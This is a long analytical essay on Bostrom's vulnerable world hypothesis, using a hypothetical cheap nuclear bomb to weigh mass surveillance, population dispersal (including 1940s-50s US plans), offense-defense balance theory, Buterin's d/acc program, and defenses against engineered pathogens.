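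The superpower would find it difficult to use force once people knew how to make the bomb. If its army invaded an unwilling country, it would be surrounded by people who could each destroy a division, and the country's government could strike the superpower's cities. The superpower would have to rely on blockade and persuasion, or have established control before anyone discovered the bomb.

### Building the system before the discovery

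Bostrom thinks it could be fatal to wait until a dangerous technology appears before preparing for it. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, and agreements between states can take decades, because some governments hold out and others change their minds. The warning might be very short. In his example, a laboratory publishes a discovery and a blogger soon explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction, which leaves governments hours or days to act.

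Easy nukes would give governments somewhat longer to build the system, since a few bombs don't end civilization. Spread over fifty years, 8,300 attackers would make 166 attempts a year. If the system took ten years to build and the share of attempts stopped rose steadily from zero to nearly all, about 830 bombs would explode in the meantime and kill 29 million people. That is 0.35 percent of humanity, well short of Bostrom's threshold, but people might abandon the cities out of fear before the system was ready.

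Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Governments would install the cameras and train the officers but begin constant surveillance only when a danger appeared. They might not learn of the easy bomb until the first explosion, so they would probably still lose one or a few cities rather than 830.

Bostrom concedes that even an idle surveillance system is dangerous. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and a powerful weapon if the wrong people came to power. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

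He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely by keeping governments from rushing into a worse project during a crisis. American history gives this some support. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency went on to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress did not end that program until 2015. This history also supports Sanchez, since the program lasted for years after the emergency that had justified it.

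### The danger of tyranny

Bostrom says that his paper contains "almost nothing" about the possible downsides of stronger policing and global governance because they are well known. Robin Hanson objects to this in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that the large literature on governance describes both benefits and harms of more governance, so anyone who looks for new benefits should look for new harms too. He also fears that existing institutions respond especially badly to extreme scenarios, and gives policymakers' handling of warnings about nanotechnology as an example.

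Bostrom briefly lists the main harms. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. People who knew that everything they said was on record might become cautious and conventional. A world government could become a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show that a better way was possible. But he does not weigh these harms against the danger from the bombs, so Hanson's complaint is fair.

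A rough comparison suggests the two dangers could be of similar size. With today's population, 8,300 explosions at 35,000 deaths each would kill about 290 million people, or 3.5 percent of humanity. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, or about 4.5 percent of China's population. Officials' fear of reporting bad news made the famine much worse. If a disaster caused by a world government killed the same share of humanity, about 375 million people would die.

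If we count only these deaths and assume the surveillance stops every bomb, it would do more harm than good only if the chance of such a disaster were above about three in four. Few people would put the chance that high. But the comparison leaves out a lot on both sides. The bombs could also cause economic collapse and civil war. A world tyranny could repeat its disasters, and its subjects would have no foreign country to flee to.

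The people who run the system come from the same population as the attackers. If one person in a million is willing to destroy a city, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 660,000 freedom officers is. Screening would help, but airlines also screen their pilots, and the rough estimate for pilots was still one in 50,000 over a career. At that rate there would be 13 such officers, and any one of them could dismiss the alarm when an accomplice built a bomb. Random panels of 100 citizens would protect well against this, because one bad member could not block an alarm that ten others had raised.

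Panels would not help against a ruler. In a note, Bostrom considers leaders who would kill a large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today, such killing would usually backfire by causing revolts and wrecking the economy. If a central AI police force could suppress any revolt and robots could replace the workers, a ruler would have less reason to hold back. Bostrom adds that such a ruler would also have less to gain from killing, since the police force would keep the ruler in power and automation would make it cheap to support everyone.

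### Safeguards and their effect on reliability

Bostrom's main reply to the fear of tyranny is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Cryptography could enforce these limits, so that a single corrupt official could not ignore them. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly hard to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

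Requiring permission can also let bombs through. Suppose three bodies must each approve a police response, and each wrongly refuses or delays 1 percent of real alarms. About 3 percent of attackers, or 74 out of 2,500, would get through. Limiting the loss to one city would require each body to err on no more than about 1 in 7,500 real alarms, even if everything else worked perfectly. The bodies would also have little time to deliberate, because a bomb takes only an afternoon to build.

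It might be better to let the software send the police immediately when it recognizes the bomb, but require permission for every other use of the recordings. The software could delete everything else within minutes. This would fit Bostrom's argument, which supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns. The limits would last only as long as the people who controlled the software wanted to keep them, or could not change it unnoticed.

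Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether people could design surveillance that increases liberty. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while protecting freedom and privacy at least as well as today's institutions do. "Provably" here means with very strong guarantees, using mathematics where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere. He considers a mathematical proof of the whole system impossible.

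Nielsen finds some encouragement in existing surveillance. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical citizen, yet he is surprised by how little harm technology companies and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and their designers rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He concludes that many obvious improvements are left to try, and cites the messaging app Signal as a service that tries to put its users first.

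The comparison with Apple is weak in one important respect, which Nielsen partly acknowledges. Apple does not have the power of life and death over its customers, who can buy another phone, whereas a freedom officer could send armed police into anyone's home and nobody could opt out. Signal protects its users by collecting very little data about them, which a system that has to see everyone's hands cannot do.

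Nielsen has not worked out a design. He calls the Panopticon an extreme solution, says it is not at all clear that any benefit would outweigh the drawbacks, and suspects that there are other solutions. His proposal is best understood as a research question, and it is a good one because governments are likely to demand surveillance after a disaster whether or not anyone has designed a safe kind.

### Whether cheap weapons justify concentrated power

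More recent writers have debated whether a few people should hold all the power if weapons become cheap and impossible to defend against. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is mainly about weapons that advanced AI might make possible, but its reasoning applies to easy nukes. It argues that because deterrence breaks down as more actors are armed, and defense is too expensive or impossible, some central authority has to stop everyone else from getting the weapons, which it can do only if it is much stronger than they are.

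The essay argues that life under such an authority would probably be tolerable. If advanced AI made the world very rich, the rulers could support everyone in comfort with a tiny share of their wealth, so it would be enough for a few of them to care about other people. Those who did care could protect themselves from ruthless rivals by threatening to retaliate with the same weapons, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from the United States.

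This argument applies less well to easy nukes than to AI. An authority that policed glass and batteries would not be especially rich, so kindness would take a larger share of its resources. The threat of retaliation also requires several rulers with their own weapons, and any of them could become an attacker.

A commenter on the essay reached almost the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that many people enjoy power over others more than they enjoy helping them, so a small group of rulers would mostly abuse everyone else. In the commenter's account, ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, because rulers then had reason to fear them. The commenter therefore saw cheap weapons that are hard to defend against as a good thing, and cited North Korea as an example of what happens when only the government has them.

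The commenter's case resembles Orwell's hope that cheap weapons would favor ordinary people, and has the same weakness, because an easy bomb would also empower tiny minorities. The commenter assumes that a small group could harm a powerful state but never defeat it, and regards that as a healthy balance. With easy nukes, most of the harm would fall on people who lived near the bomb rather than on rulers, who could move to remote bunkers.

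The commenter's distrust of rulers is still well founded, and the essay gives little evidence that rulers would be kind. A monopoly of force would be easier to accept if the public could remove the people who held it. Removing them requires secret ballots, private meetings and a press that can protect its sources, and a camera around every neck would threaten all three.

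## Checking whether spreading out the population would be enough

If nobody can reliably stop the bombs, people can still reduce the damage each one does by living farther apart. This strategy, which planners call dispersal, requires no warning of an attack and no knowledge of who the attackers are. American scientists and officials took it seriously for about ten years after Hiroshima, so we have plans and cost estimates to examine.

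### How density changes the death toll

Suppose a 15-kiloton bomb kills everyone in an area of 10 square kilometers, about the area that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed. At 10,000 people per square kilometer, roughly the density of the old County of London, it kills 100,000. At 1,000 per square kilometer it kills 10,000, so the 2,500 bombs in the main case kill 25 million people instead of 250 million.

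A density of 1,000 people per square kilometer is not extreme. The urban area of Atlanta has fewer than 800, and most of its residents live in ordinary suburbs.

Larger bombs undo much of the benefit of spreading out. By the cube-root rule, a one-megaton bomb does the same damage four times as far away as a 15-kiloton bomb, so it destroys about 16 times the area, or 160 square kilometers.

| People per square km | Deaths per 15-kiloton bomb | Deaths from 2,500 | Deaths per 1-megaton bomb | Deaths from 2,500 |
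|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 250 million | 1.6 million | More than everyone alive in 1950 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 25 million | 160,000 | 400 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 16,000 | 40 million |

With one-megaton bombs, a tenfold cut in population density would still leave 400 million dead, which is above Bostrom's threshold of 375 million for 1950. Raising the yield from 15 kilotons to one megaton more than offsets the cut. People would have to live at roughly the density of farmland to bring the deaths well below the threshold.

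These figures are somewhat high for bombs in trucks, because an explosion at ground level destroys only about a third of the area assumed here. But they leave out fallout. If each of 2,500 bombs contaminated as large an area as Castle Bravo did, the fallout could cover nearly a third of the world's land. Spreading people out would not protect them from it, so they would still need the cheap shelters discussed earlier.

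In *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, Hitch and Capron (1952) estimated how many people would die if the United States bombed Soviet cities from largest to smallest. Both were economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. The first five 5-megaton bombs would kill 6.9 million people, but the last five of fifty would kill only 0.8 million. Dispersal would, in effect, leave attackers with only small targets, so each bomb would kill fewer people.

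The shape of a city matters too. Planners in the 1940s discussed "linear" cities, which are long and narrow, and "cellular" cities, which are small units separated by open country. If a bomb destroys a circle of four square miles, the whole circle fits inside a city three miles square. In a city of the same area that is one mile wide and nine miles long, about half of the circle falls on open country.

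### The ribbon cities of 1946

Szilard told a Senate committee soon after the war that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to relocate its industry and population. He thought the Soviet Union could do it in two or three years.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller published a plan with the same total cost, about $200 billion, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1946. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who blogs about the history of bad ideas, describes it with great scorn. Everyone in cities of more than 50,000 people would move to new towns along the lines of a grid covering the country. The lines could bend to suit the terrain. The three would have preferred to put the cities underground but considered it too expensive. They proposed building 20 million homes and moving industry, preferably underground, all within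 ten years.

At the household size of the time, 20 million homes would have housed about 68 million people, nearly half of all Americans. The estimated cost was close to 90% of a year's national output. Ptak thinks this estimate was far too low, and doubts that the country had enough builders or materials.

He is probably right about the cost but too pessimistic about the homes. The plan allowed $10,000 per home, which also had to pay for the factories, roads, power lines and schools. But Americans started building about 15 million homes during the 1950s, many of them in new suburbs. The country could very likely have built 20 million in a decade if it had wanted to, though moving the industry would have been much harder.

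### Wiener's life belts

In December 1950, *Life* magazine published a cheaper plan by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and colleagues at MIT. It left the cities where they were. As Ptak (2010) explains in another post, an eight-lane highway would circle each city ten miles beyond its built-up edge, with a six-track railway five miles farther out. The land between them would stay open for farms and, after an attack, tent cities. It would already have hospitals, fuel depots, shopping centers and utilities.

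Ptak objects that the plan works only if people have plenty of warning, leave in good order and face a single old-fashioned bomb. An enemy could bomb the belt as well, and fallout could reach the tents. Some of this criticism relies on hindsight, since nobody had yet tested a hydrogen bomb. But the lack of warning would be just as serious a problem with easy nukes, because a bomb in a parked truck would explode without warning.

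The belt would be more useful after an explosion. If a city's built-up area extends five miles from its center, the belt lies between 15 and 20 miles out and covers about 550 square miles. A million refugees spread evenly across it would have a density of about 700 people per square kilometer, so a second 15-kiloton bomb would kill about 7,000 of them.

### What the government did

The United States government adopted a much more modest policy in August 1951. In *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, President Truman (1951) noted that companies had spent about $18 billion a year on new plants and equipment over the previous four years, largely in areas that were already heavily industrialized. He did not propose to break up those areas, because he thought their concentration helped make them efficient and the policy must not cripple them, "lest the remedy become worse than the ill."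 The policy therefore applied mainly to new and expanding industries.

The government mostly used incentives. Companies that built on dispersed sites could get tax advantages, scarce materials, emergency loans and defense contracts. The usual standard was a site 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or highly industrialized area.

Galison's *War against the Center* describes how the Commerce Department asked communities to work out for themselves where a bomb would do the most damage. Local planners marked factories and census tracts on a map, then laid transparent circles over them to show the area an atomic bomb would destroy. Any circle with more than 16,000 workers in defense-related industries or 200,000 residents became part of a target zone. New plants were supposed to go at least ten miles outside that zone.

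By early 1956, federal officials had approved some 58 of these local surveys. Projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax advantages by June 1955, but a company could qualify with a factory it already wanted to build in the suburbs, where land was cheaper, so the total does not measure how much industry moved because of the bomb. Galison writes that housing shortages, land prices and racial tension were already pushing people and businesses outward, and argues that fear of the bomb added to these forces.

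The policy did little to reduce the existing concentrations. In 1954 Ben Moreell, a retired admiral who chaired a steel company, warned that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three quarters of American steelmaking capacity. His advisory council wanted to disperse a quarter of that capacity, at a cost of about $10 billion for steel alone.

### Why nobody dispersed the cities

Hitch and Capron supported moving some critical facilities, especially military ones, but gave three reasons against dispersing whole cities, one of which was cost. They estimated that if the United States spent everything it produced beyond current consumption on dispersal, including the money meant for new weapons, it could have a dispersed economy by 1960, somewhat smaller than the existing one. If that surplus was a third of national output (a guess), eight years of it would equal nearly three years of output, about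 three times the cost of the 1946 plan.

They also thought dispersal would provide little protection against the Soviet Union, which could change its targets or build more bombs. A country that spread out its cities might still lose its steel industry, and if it spread out its factories instead, its city residents would still be exposed.

This objection is weaker for easy nukes. A lone attacker with one bomb is unlikely to study which steel mills an economy depends on. As with shelters, the number of people willing to attack limits the number of attacks, so making each bomb less deadly reduces total deaths. Some attackers might, however, respond to a more spread-out population by making several bombs.

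Their third reason was political. Washington would have to either decide where every factory went or frighten people into moving on their own, which they expected to cause "a great deal of inefficient, damaging, irrational action." In the easy nukes world, people would already be frightened by the bombs, and voters who had refused to pay for new towns in 1950 would probably demand them after losing several cities.

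### Dispersing under attack

Germany showed during the Second World War that a country can disperse some industries quickly. After Allied raids in the second half of 1943, the government split its aircraft factories among hundreds of sites, many of them in forest clearings. Galison reports that airframe production still rose in 1944. The ball bearing plants at Schweinfurt suffered their most destructive raid in October 1943, and half of the factory had moved elsewhere by the following August.

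These successes are a limited precedent. The government could compel companies to move and used forced labor, and it moved machines rather than whole populations. It also started too late to disperse its nitrogen and methanol plants successfully.

Germany could not move its power stations, and American analysts concluded after the war that bombing 45 of them would have endangered the whole German economy. Solar panels and wind turbines, which supplied about 15 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, have since made power generation easier to spread out. But ports still need deep water, and dams need suitable valleys. An explosion at a dam can also kill far more people than the density of the nearby towns would suggest. When the Banqiao dam and others failed in China in 1975, the flood and the hunger and disease that followed killed between 26,000 and 240,000 people.

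A dispersed country would still have some very valuable targets, such as dams, ports and large power stations. Guards could watch a few hundred of these sites much more closely than they could watch every city street, and engineers could lower the water behind the most dangerous dams.

### What the world would lose without cities

Cities make people more productive because workers find suitable jobs more easily, companies find specialized suppliers, and people learn from one another. Economists commonly estimate that doubling a city's density raises output per worker by 2 to 5 percent, after adjusting for the tendency of skilled people to move to dense cities. A tenfold cut in density is a little more than three halvings, so it would lower output per worker by 6 to 15 percent. A hundredfold cut would lower it by 12 to 28 percent.

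Even the largest of these losses is well below the 50 percent in Bostrom's economic criterion. But economists get these estimates by comparing existing places, and a small town today can buy machines, medicine and software that people in big cities developed. Atlanta, for example, is prosperous at low density partly because it trades with New York and Tokyo. If every city disappeared, the loss could be greater than these estimates.

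Distance explains part of the loss. Suppose a specialized hospital needs a million people within reach to keep its surgeons busy. At 10,000 people per square kilometer, a million people live within about 6 kilometers of the hospital. That radius grows to about 18 kilometers at 1,000 people per square kilometer, and to about 56 kilometers at 100. Cars would make an 18-kilometer trip bearable today, but most of the world's families did not have a car in 1950.

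Slower invention could eventually cost more than longer journeys. If breaking up the cities reduced economic growth from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent (another guess), output after fifty years would be 22 percent lower than otherwise.

Construction would be an additional cost. Nearly half of the world's people now live in cities, which is about the share of Americans that the 1946 plan would have moved. Dispersing them would cost roughly a year of world output by that plan's figures, and nearly three years by Hitch and Capron's. Spread over ten years, this would take between 10 and 30 percent of output each year. GDP would not fall, because construction counts as output, but people would have much less to live on. Underground cities would cost far more, at nearly six years of output.

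### Planned dispersal and panicked flight

Without a plan, the flight from the cities that Bostrom predicts might at first put people in more danger than staying would.

Many refugees who left the city for safety would end up in camps. Aid agencies try to give each person in a camp at least 45 square meters, including roads and shared facilities. That works out to about 22,000 people per square kilometer, more than twice the density of the old County of London. A 15-kiloton bomb in such a camp could kill over 200,000 people. Wiener's plan would avoid this by having land and utilities ready over a much larger area.

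In the 1946 essay that Air Force Magazine reproduces, Brodie considered evacuating cities during a crisis. He doubted that shelters would work, and evacuation seemed to him the only way to protect city dwellers, but he thought it involved "nearly insuperable problems". Hitch and Capron wanted the government to prepare evacuations because they feared disorganized flight after the first attack. They also recommended storing food outside the cities, since millions of homeless survivors would need it.

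The economic difference is even larger. If people flee, the factories and offices they leave behind produce nothing, and based on the earlier history, world output could then fall by half. In a planned move, a factory keeps working until its replacement opens. People also have a reason to stay in their new towns. If 50 bombs a year killed 10,000 people each, a person's yearly risk of dying in an explosion would be about 1 in 5,000, close to the traffic risk that Americans accepted in 1950.

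Dispersal would take time, however. Suppose it begins with the first explosion and takes ten years, during which deaths per bomb fall steadily from 100,000 to 10,000. The 500 bombs set off in those years would kill about 27 million people, and the other 2,000 would kill 20 million over the following forty years. The total of about 47 million is almost twice the toll if people had dispersed beforehand, but less than a fifth of the toll with no dispersal.

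Governments would probably have to steer the flight rather than prevent it. They could open land, roads and water supplies in many places at once, so that refugees spread out from the start and later replaced their tents with houses. This would be untidy and expensive, but Germany's experience suggests that industry could follow the refugees faster than peacetime planners assumed.

### Whether attackers would lose interest

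Some attackers might not bother to bomb a small town. A government that wants to cripple an enemy gains little by killing 10,000 people and destroying a few workshops, and it still risks retaliation. An extortionist's threat would be weaker. Terrorists who choose famous places would have fewer to choose from, although a parliament or a holy site can be famous even with few people nearby.

Dispersal would do much less to discourage people who simply want to kill. A bomb that kills 10,000 people is still more than three times as deadly as the September 11 attacks, and mass shooters act when they can expect to kill perhaps ten or twenty. If dispersal discouraged one attacker in five, 2,000 bombs would still explode and kill 20 million people.

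### Which versions of the bomb dispersal could handle

The following table gives the share of humanity killed at three population densities. Unless noted, it assumes that one person in a million is willing to attack and that each bomb is 15 kilotons. It also assumes that everyone has dispersed before the attacks begin. Bostrom's threshold is 15 percent.

| Version | 10,000 per square km | 1,000 per square km | 100 per square km |
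|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of five, a year's work, a few kilotons | 0.6% | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |
| One bomb per attacker | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ten bombs per attacker | Far over 15% | 10% | 1% |
| One bomb per attacker, one willing person in 50,000 | Far over 15% | 20% | 2% |
| One 1-megaton bomb per attacker | Far over 15% | 16% | 1.6% |
| Ten 1-megaton bombs per attacker | Far over 15% | Far over 15% | 16% |

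If five people need a year to make the bomb, most cities would survive without being broken up, and breaking them up would cost far more than it saved.

Dispersal helps most in the main case, where each attacker has one 15-kiloton bomb. Deaths in that case stay below the threshold even without dispersal, so its main benefit is economic. People who already live in safer places have less reason to abandon their homes and jobs, and losing 6 to 15 percent of productivity is much better than a collapse. World output would probably stay above half its former level, provided most people moved before trade and credit broke down. Dispersal is the only remedy so far that could plausibly prevent devastation in the main case without secrecy or constant surveillance, though there would still be about 50 explosions a year.

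Suburbs are too densely populated to be a sufficient defense against one-megaton bombs. At 100 people per square kilometer, the 1950 population of 2.5 billion would have needed 25 million square kilometers, about a sixth of the world's land. Today's 8.3 billion would need 83 million, which is most of the land that is not desert, rock or ice, and much of that is farms and forest. A density of 300 is more realistic, and one such bomb per attacker would then directly kill about 5 percent of humanity. That is below the threshold, but fallout on the farmland could push the total higher, and hardly anything like a city would remain.

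In the "very easy nukes" scenario, an attacker could build ten thermonuclear weapons in two weeks. If people were spread out at 300 per square kilometer and each attacker set off ten one-megaton bombs, the attacks would kill nearly half of humanity. Spreading people out would therefore keep losses below the threshold only if police caught most attackers after their first or second bomb.

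## Judging what the case shows about other dangerous technologies

The earlier tests of shelters, detectors and interception suggest that an easy bomb would be extremely hard to defend against. Because Bostrom invented this bomb, the example can refute only the claim that defense catches up with every possible weapon, and does not show that defense will fail against real ones.

### The view that defense catches up

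The physicist David Deutsch states this optimism in its most general form. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, if they have the right knowledge. In his view, if no law of nature forbids protecting a city from a bomb, cities are unprotected only because nobody has yet worked out how. He does not promise that solutions will arrive in time. He wants civilization to create knowledge quickly so that it stays ahead of its enemies.

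The "easy nukes" thought experiment does not refute Deutsch, since scientists in that world might find a perfect defense after two hundred years of research. But cities would need it within months, and their collapse could end the research. Eliminating a threat completely can take a long time, as it did with smallpox. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

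Real nuclear weapons are a better counterexample than hypothetical easy ones to the idea that defense catches up quickly. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can stop a large missile attack. Cities have survived because fissile material is scarce and governments fear retaliation.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok bases a case for optimism on data about deaths in war as a share of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate jumps up and down, but he sees almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The death rate was about the same in 1640 as in 1940.

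Tabarrok finds similar stability in computing and genome sequencing. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects a new technology to upset the balance between attack and defense has the burden of proof.

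### Attackers with nothing to lose

Deaths in war are a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, which led to four years of slaughter. An attacker with an overwhelming advantage may win quickly and kill fewer people. The worst wars may also have become deadlier even if the typical war has not. In the same data, wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 appear only after 1600, though such wars are so rare that the increase could be due to chance.

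Tabarrok's graph might not even show that something was badly wrong in the easy nukes world. In the main case, 50 bombs a year kill 1.75 million people, or 70 per 100,000 of the 1950 population. Several real wars have had higher death rates. The death rate could therefore stay within the historical range even if the world lost 50 city centers every year and people abandoned many of the others.

Long-run stability would also be little comfort to people who lost everything during a temporary imbalance. Many societies fell to conquerors whose military advantage later disappeared.

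Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense has been stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it conquers, and a hacker needs to protect his own computer. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore both helps and hurts everyone who has something to protect. This is plausible for wars between states, which account for much of his data. But it gives no reassurance about the apocalyptic residual, who may have no territory to hold and may not care whether they live.

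Tabarrok's data on computing and biology are more relevant to individuals, but they have a different weakness. If a weapon takes ten steps and technology makes nine of them easy, the number of attacks can stay at zero until the tenth becomes easy too. He accepts that such thresholds might exist but wants evidence for them. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence from anyone who predicts a real weapon, but the easy nukes scenario assumes that the threshold has been crossed.

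### Buterin's program for favoring defense

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, thinks people should choose which technologies to speed up rather than assume that defense will win. He calls his program d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His essay *d/acc* (2025) recommends building technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He developed the idea largely out of concern about advanced AI, but also applies it to disease, computer security and physical protection.

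Buterin explains the program by asking what happens if people drop one part of it. If they spread power widely but ignore defense, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone seizing permanent power by promising protection. If they build defenses under central control, whoever controls them may become the danger. He cites the "freedom tag" from Bostrom's Panopticon as an extreme example. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he warned that putting all power into one organization could create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". If people try to slow technology down, whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he does not think such strategies can work forever.

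Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by "rule by the strongest". Bostrom predicts something similar for easy nukes, so the two disagree less about what such a world would be like than about what to do before anyone reaches it.

Buterin has also argued that an attacker's advantage in one area need not be fatal, because strong defenses in other areas can compensate. His example is the cannon, which defeated castle walls without clearly making warfare as a whole favor the attacker. The argument works when defenders can switch to another method of protection, but with easy nukes, secure computers and good vaccines would not protect a city from a bomb inside it.

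Dispersal and fallout shelters fit Buterin's d/acc program best of the measures tested earlier, since they protect people without surveillance. Buterin names Switzerland as a model. But Swiss shelters can't protect people who have no time to reach them, and dispersal fails against many hydrogen bombs. The program offers little else once the easy bomb exists, and its main value would come earlier, in steering research toward protection.

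### What happens when both sides invest more

Political scientists call the relative ease of attack and defense the "offense-defense balance". In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides spend more, the increase first helps the attacker and later helps the defender in several kinds of conflict.

One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If their discoveries are independent, the number that only the attacker knows is, on average,

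A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more effort gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Eventually, the defender finds nearly all of them. Border defense follows the same pattern. A wall along half of a border is easy to go around, so completing it more than doubles its value.

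Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully protecting a point must stop an attack there. Second, a defender with enough money must be able to fully protect every point. Third, if the defender spends less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Fourth, the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point and succeed at least partly if it gets through at any point.

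Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, 9 percent of the missiles get through. That is 9 out of 100 or 18 out of 200, so doubling both sides' spending doubles the damage. The defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors to block every path, and the interceptors would get in one another's way.

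The paper leaves terrorism for future work, but its conditions help explain the results for easy nukes. Radiation detectors fail the first condition, because even a detector at every door would not detect the bomb. Buying more of them therefore never becomes worthwhile. Bostrom's Panopticon is meant to protect every point by watching every person. If its software could recognize the bomb and the police could arrive in time, it could meet all four conditions. But a Panopticon that covered half the world would be worth much less than half as much as a complete one, since attackers could move to the unwatched half.

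### Why knowledge of the bomb favors attackers

More knowledge, like more spending, can help attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without giving either much protection. The design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Basic facts about the size of explosions and the danger of fallout do help defenders, but they can learn those facts without learning how to make a bomb.

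Shevlane and Dafoe add that wider access to nuclear weapons can deter attackers who fear retaliation. This matters for India and Pakistan but much less for a lone attacker.

They also ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or whether a small change could remove it. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Nobody could fix this with a software update, and the only complete solution was to give up master keys, which are useful. Cities have a much worse version of this problem, because people living and working close together makes a city valuable but also lets a bomb kill so many of them.

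### Whether there is a single balance

A 2026 essay from The Course Correct argues that whether a technology favors attack or defense depends on who is fighting, where, and what they want, so it may be a mistake to ask the question about the technology alone. In its example, seizing half of a mountainous country costs the invader three times what it costs the defender to prevent it. If the invader wants the whole country, the defender has to spread its army thin and the costs become equal.

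Protection can also make other conflicts worse. The essay imagines a country that builds walls to keep out one neighbor's army. The walls also make a disease released inside the country less likely to spread back to a second, hostile neighbor, so that neighbor becomes more willing to release one. Similarly, in a world with easy nukes, leaders who moved into deep bunkers would have less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to attack.

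*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about computer security. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean cost, damage, difficulty and several other things, and the paper doubts that deciding which side is ahead is very useful, since the aim is to help defenders either way.

The earlier tests support this criticism. Shelters can protect the people inside but not the buildings above, so whether defense works depends on whether the goal is to save lives or the city. Still, the essay accepts that treating society as the defender makes sense against a lone terrorist, so its warning about rivals who provoke each other applies mainly to states.

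### A checklist for other weapons

We can ask the specific questions that decided the earlier tests instead of looking for a single balance. The table compares easy nukes with an engineered pathogen, a disease that someone has altered to spread or kill more effectively. The answers for the pathogen are rough because pathogens differ so much.

| Question | Easy nukes | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
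| How much warning do people get? | None from a bomb in a parked truck | Days or weeks, if doctors notice the first cases |
| How fast does the harm happen? | Seconds for the blast | Weeks or months |
| Does the weapon have a detectable signature? | No, it looks like household goods | Yes, a genetic sequence that tests can recognize once scientists have read it |
| Are the ingredients rare? | No | Partly, since the work takes skill and equipment |
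| What does protection cost? | $3,000 per person for a blast shelter | Perhaps $100 per person for cleaner indoor air (a guess), plus vaccines |
| How many failures can defenders tolerate? | One in 2,500 attempts, to lose only one city | Many infections, but few uncontrolled outbreaks |

People can be reasonably safe from a weapon even if not every factor is in their favor. Real nuclear weapons do harm as quickly as easy ones would and are as costly to protect against, but their rare ingredients have kept them away from private attackers.

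The pathogen is easier to defend against than easy nukes, mainly because people have time to act after the attack. A bomb does most of its damage before anyone can respond, whereas most victims of an epidemic catch the disease from someone else days or weeks later. Some treatments work even after exposure. For example, smallpox vaccination within about three days usually prevents the disease or makes it milder.

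Several partly effective measures can also stop an epidemic when combined. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If air filters cut this by half, the number falls to 1.5. If masks, tests and staying home prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, so an outbreak with 1,000 current cases would infect about 9,000 more people before dying out. Together, these measures prevent only 70 percent of transmission, far less than the 99.96 percent of easy bombs that police would have to stop.

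In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that is stopped by several defenses. Air filters are already common, pocket devices detect the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60 percent of people follow simple advice to wear masks and stay home when infected, and the disease disappears in two months. The story shows how the defenses could work together, but Buterin chose a virus that they could stop. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, defenders would have to prevent more than 90 percent of transmission.

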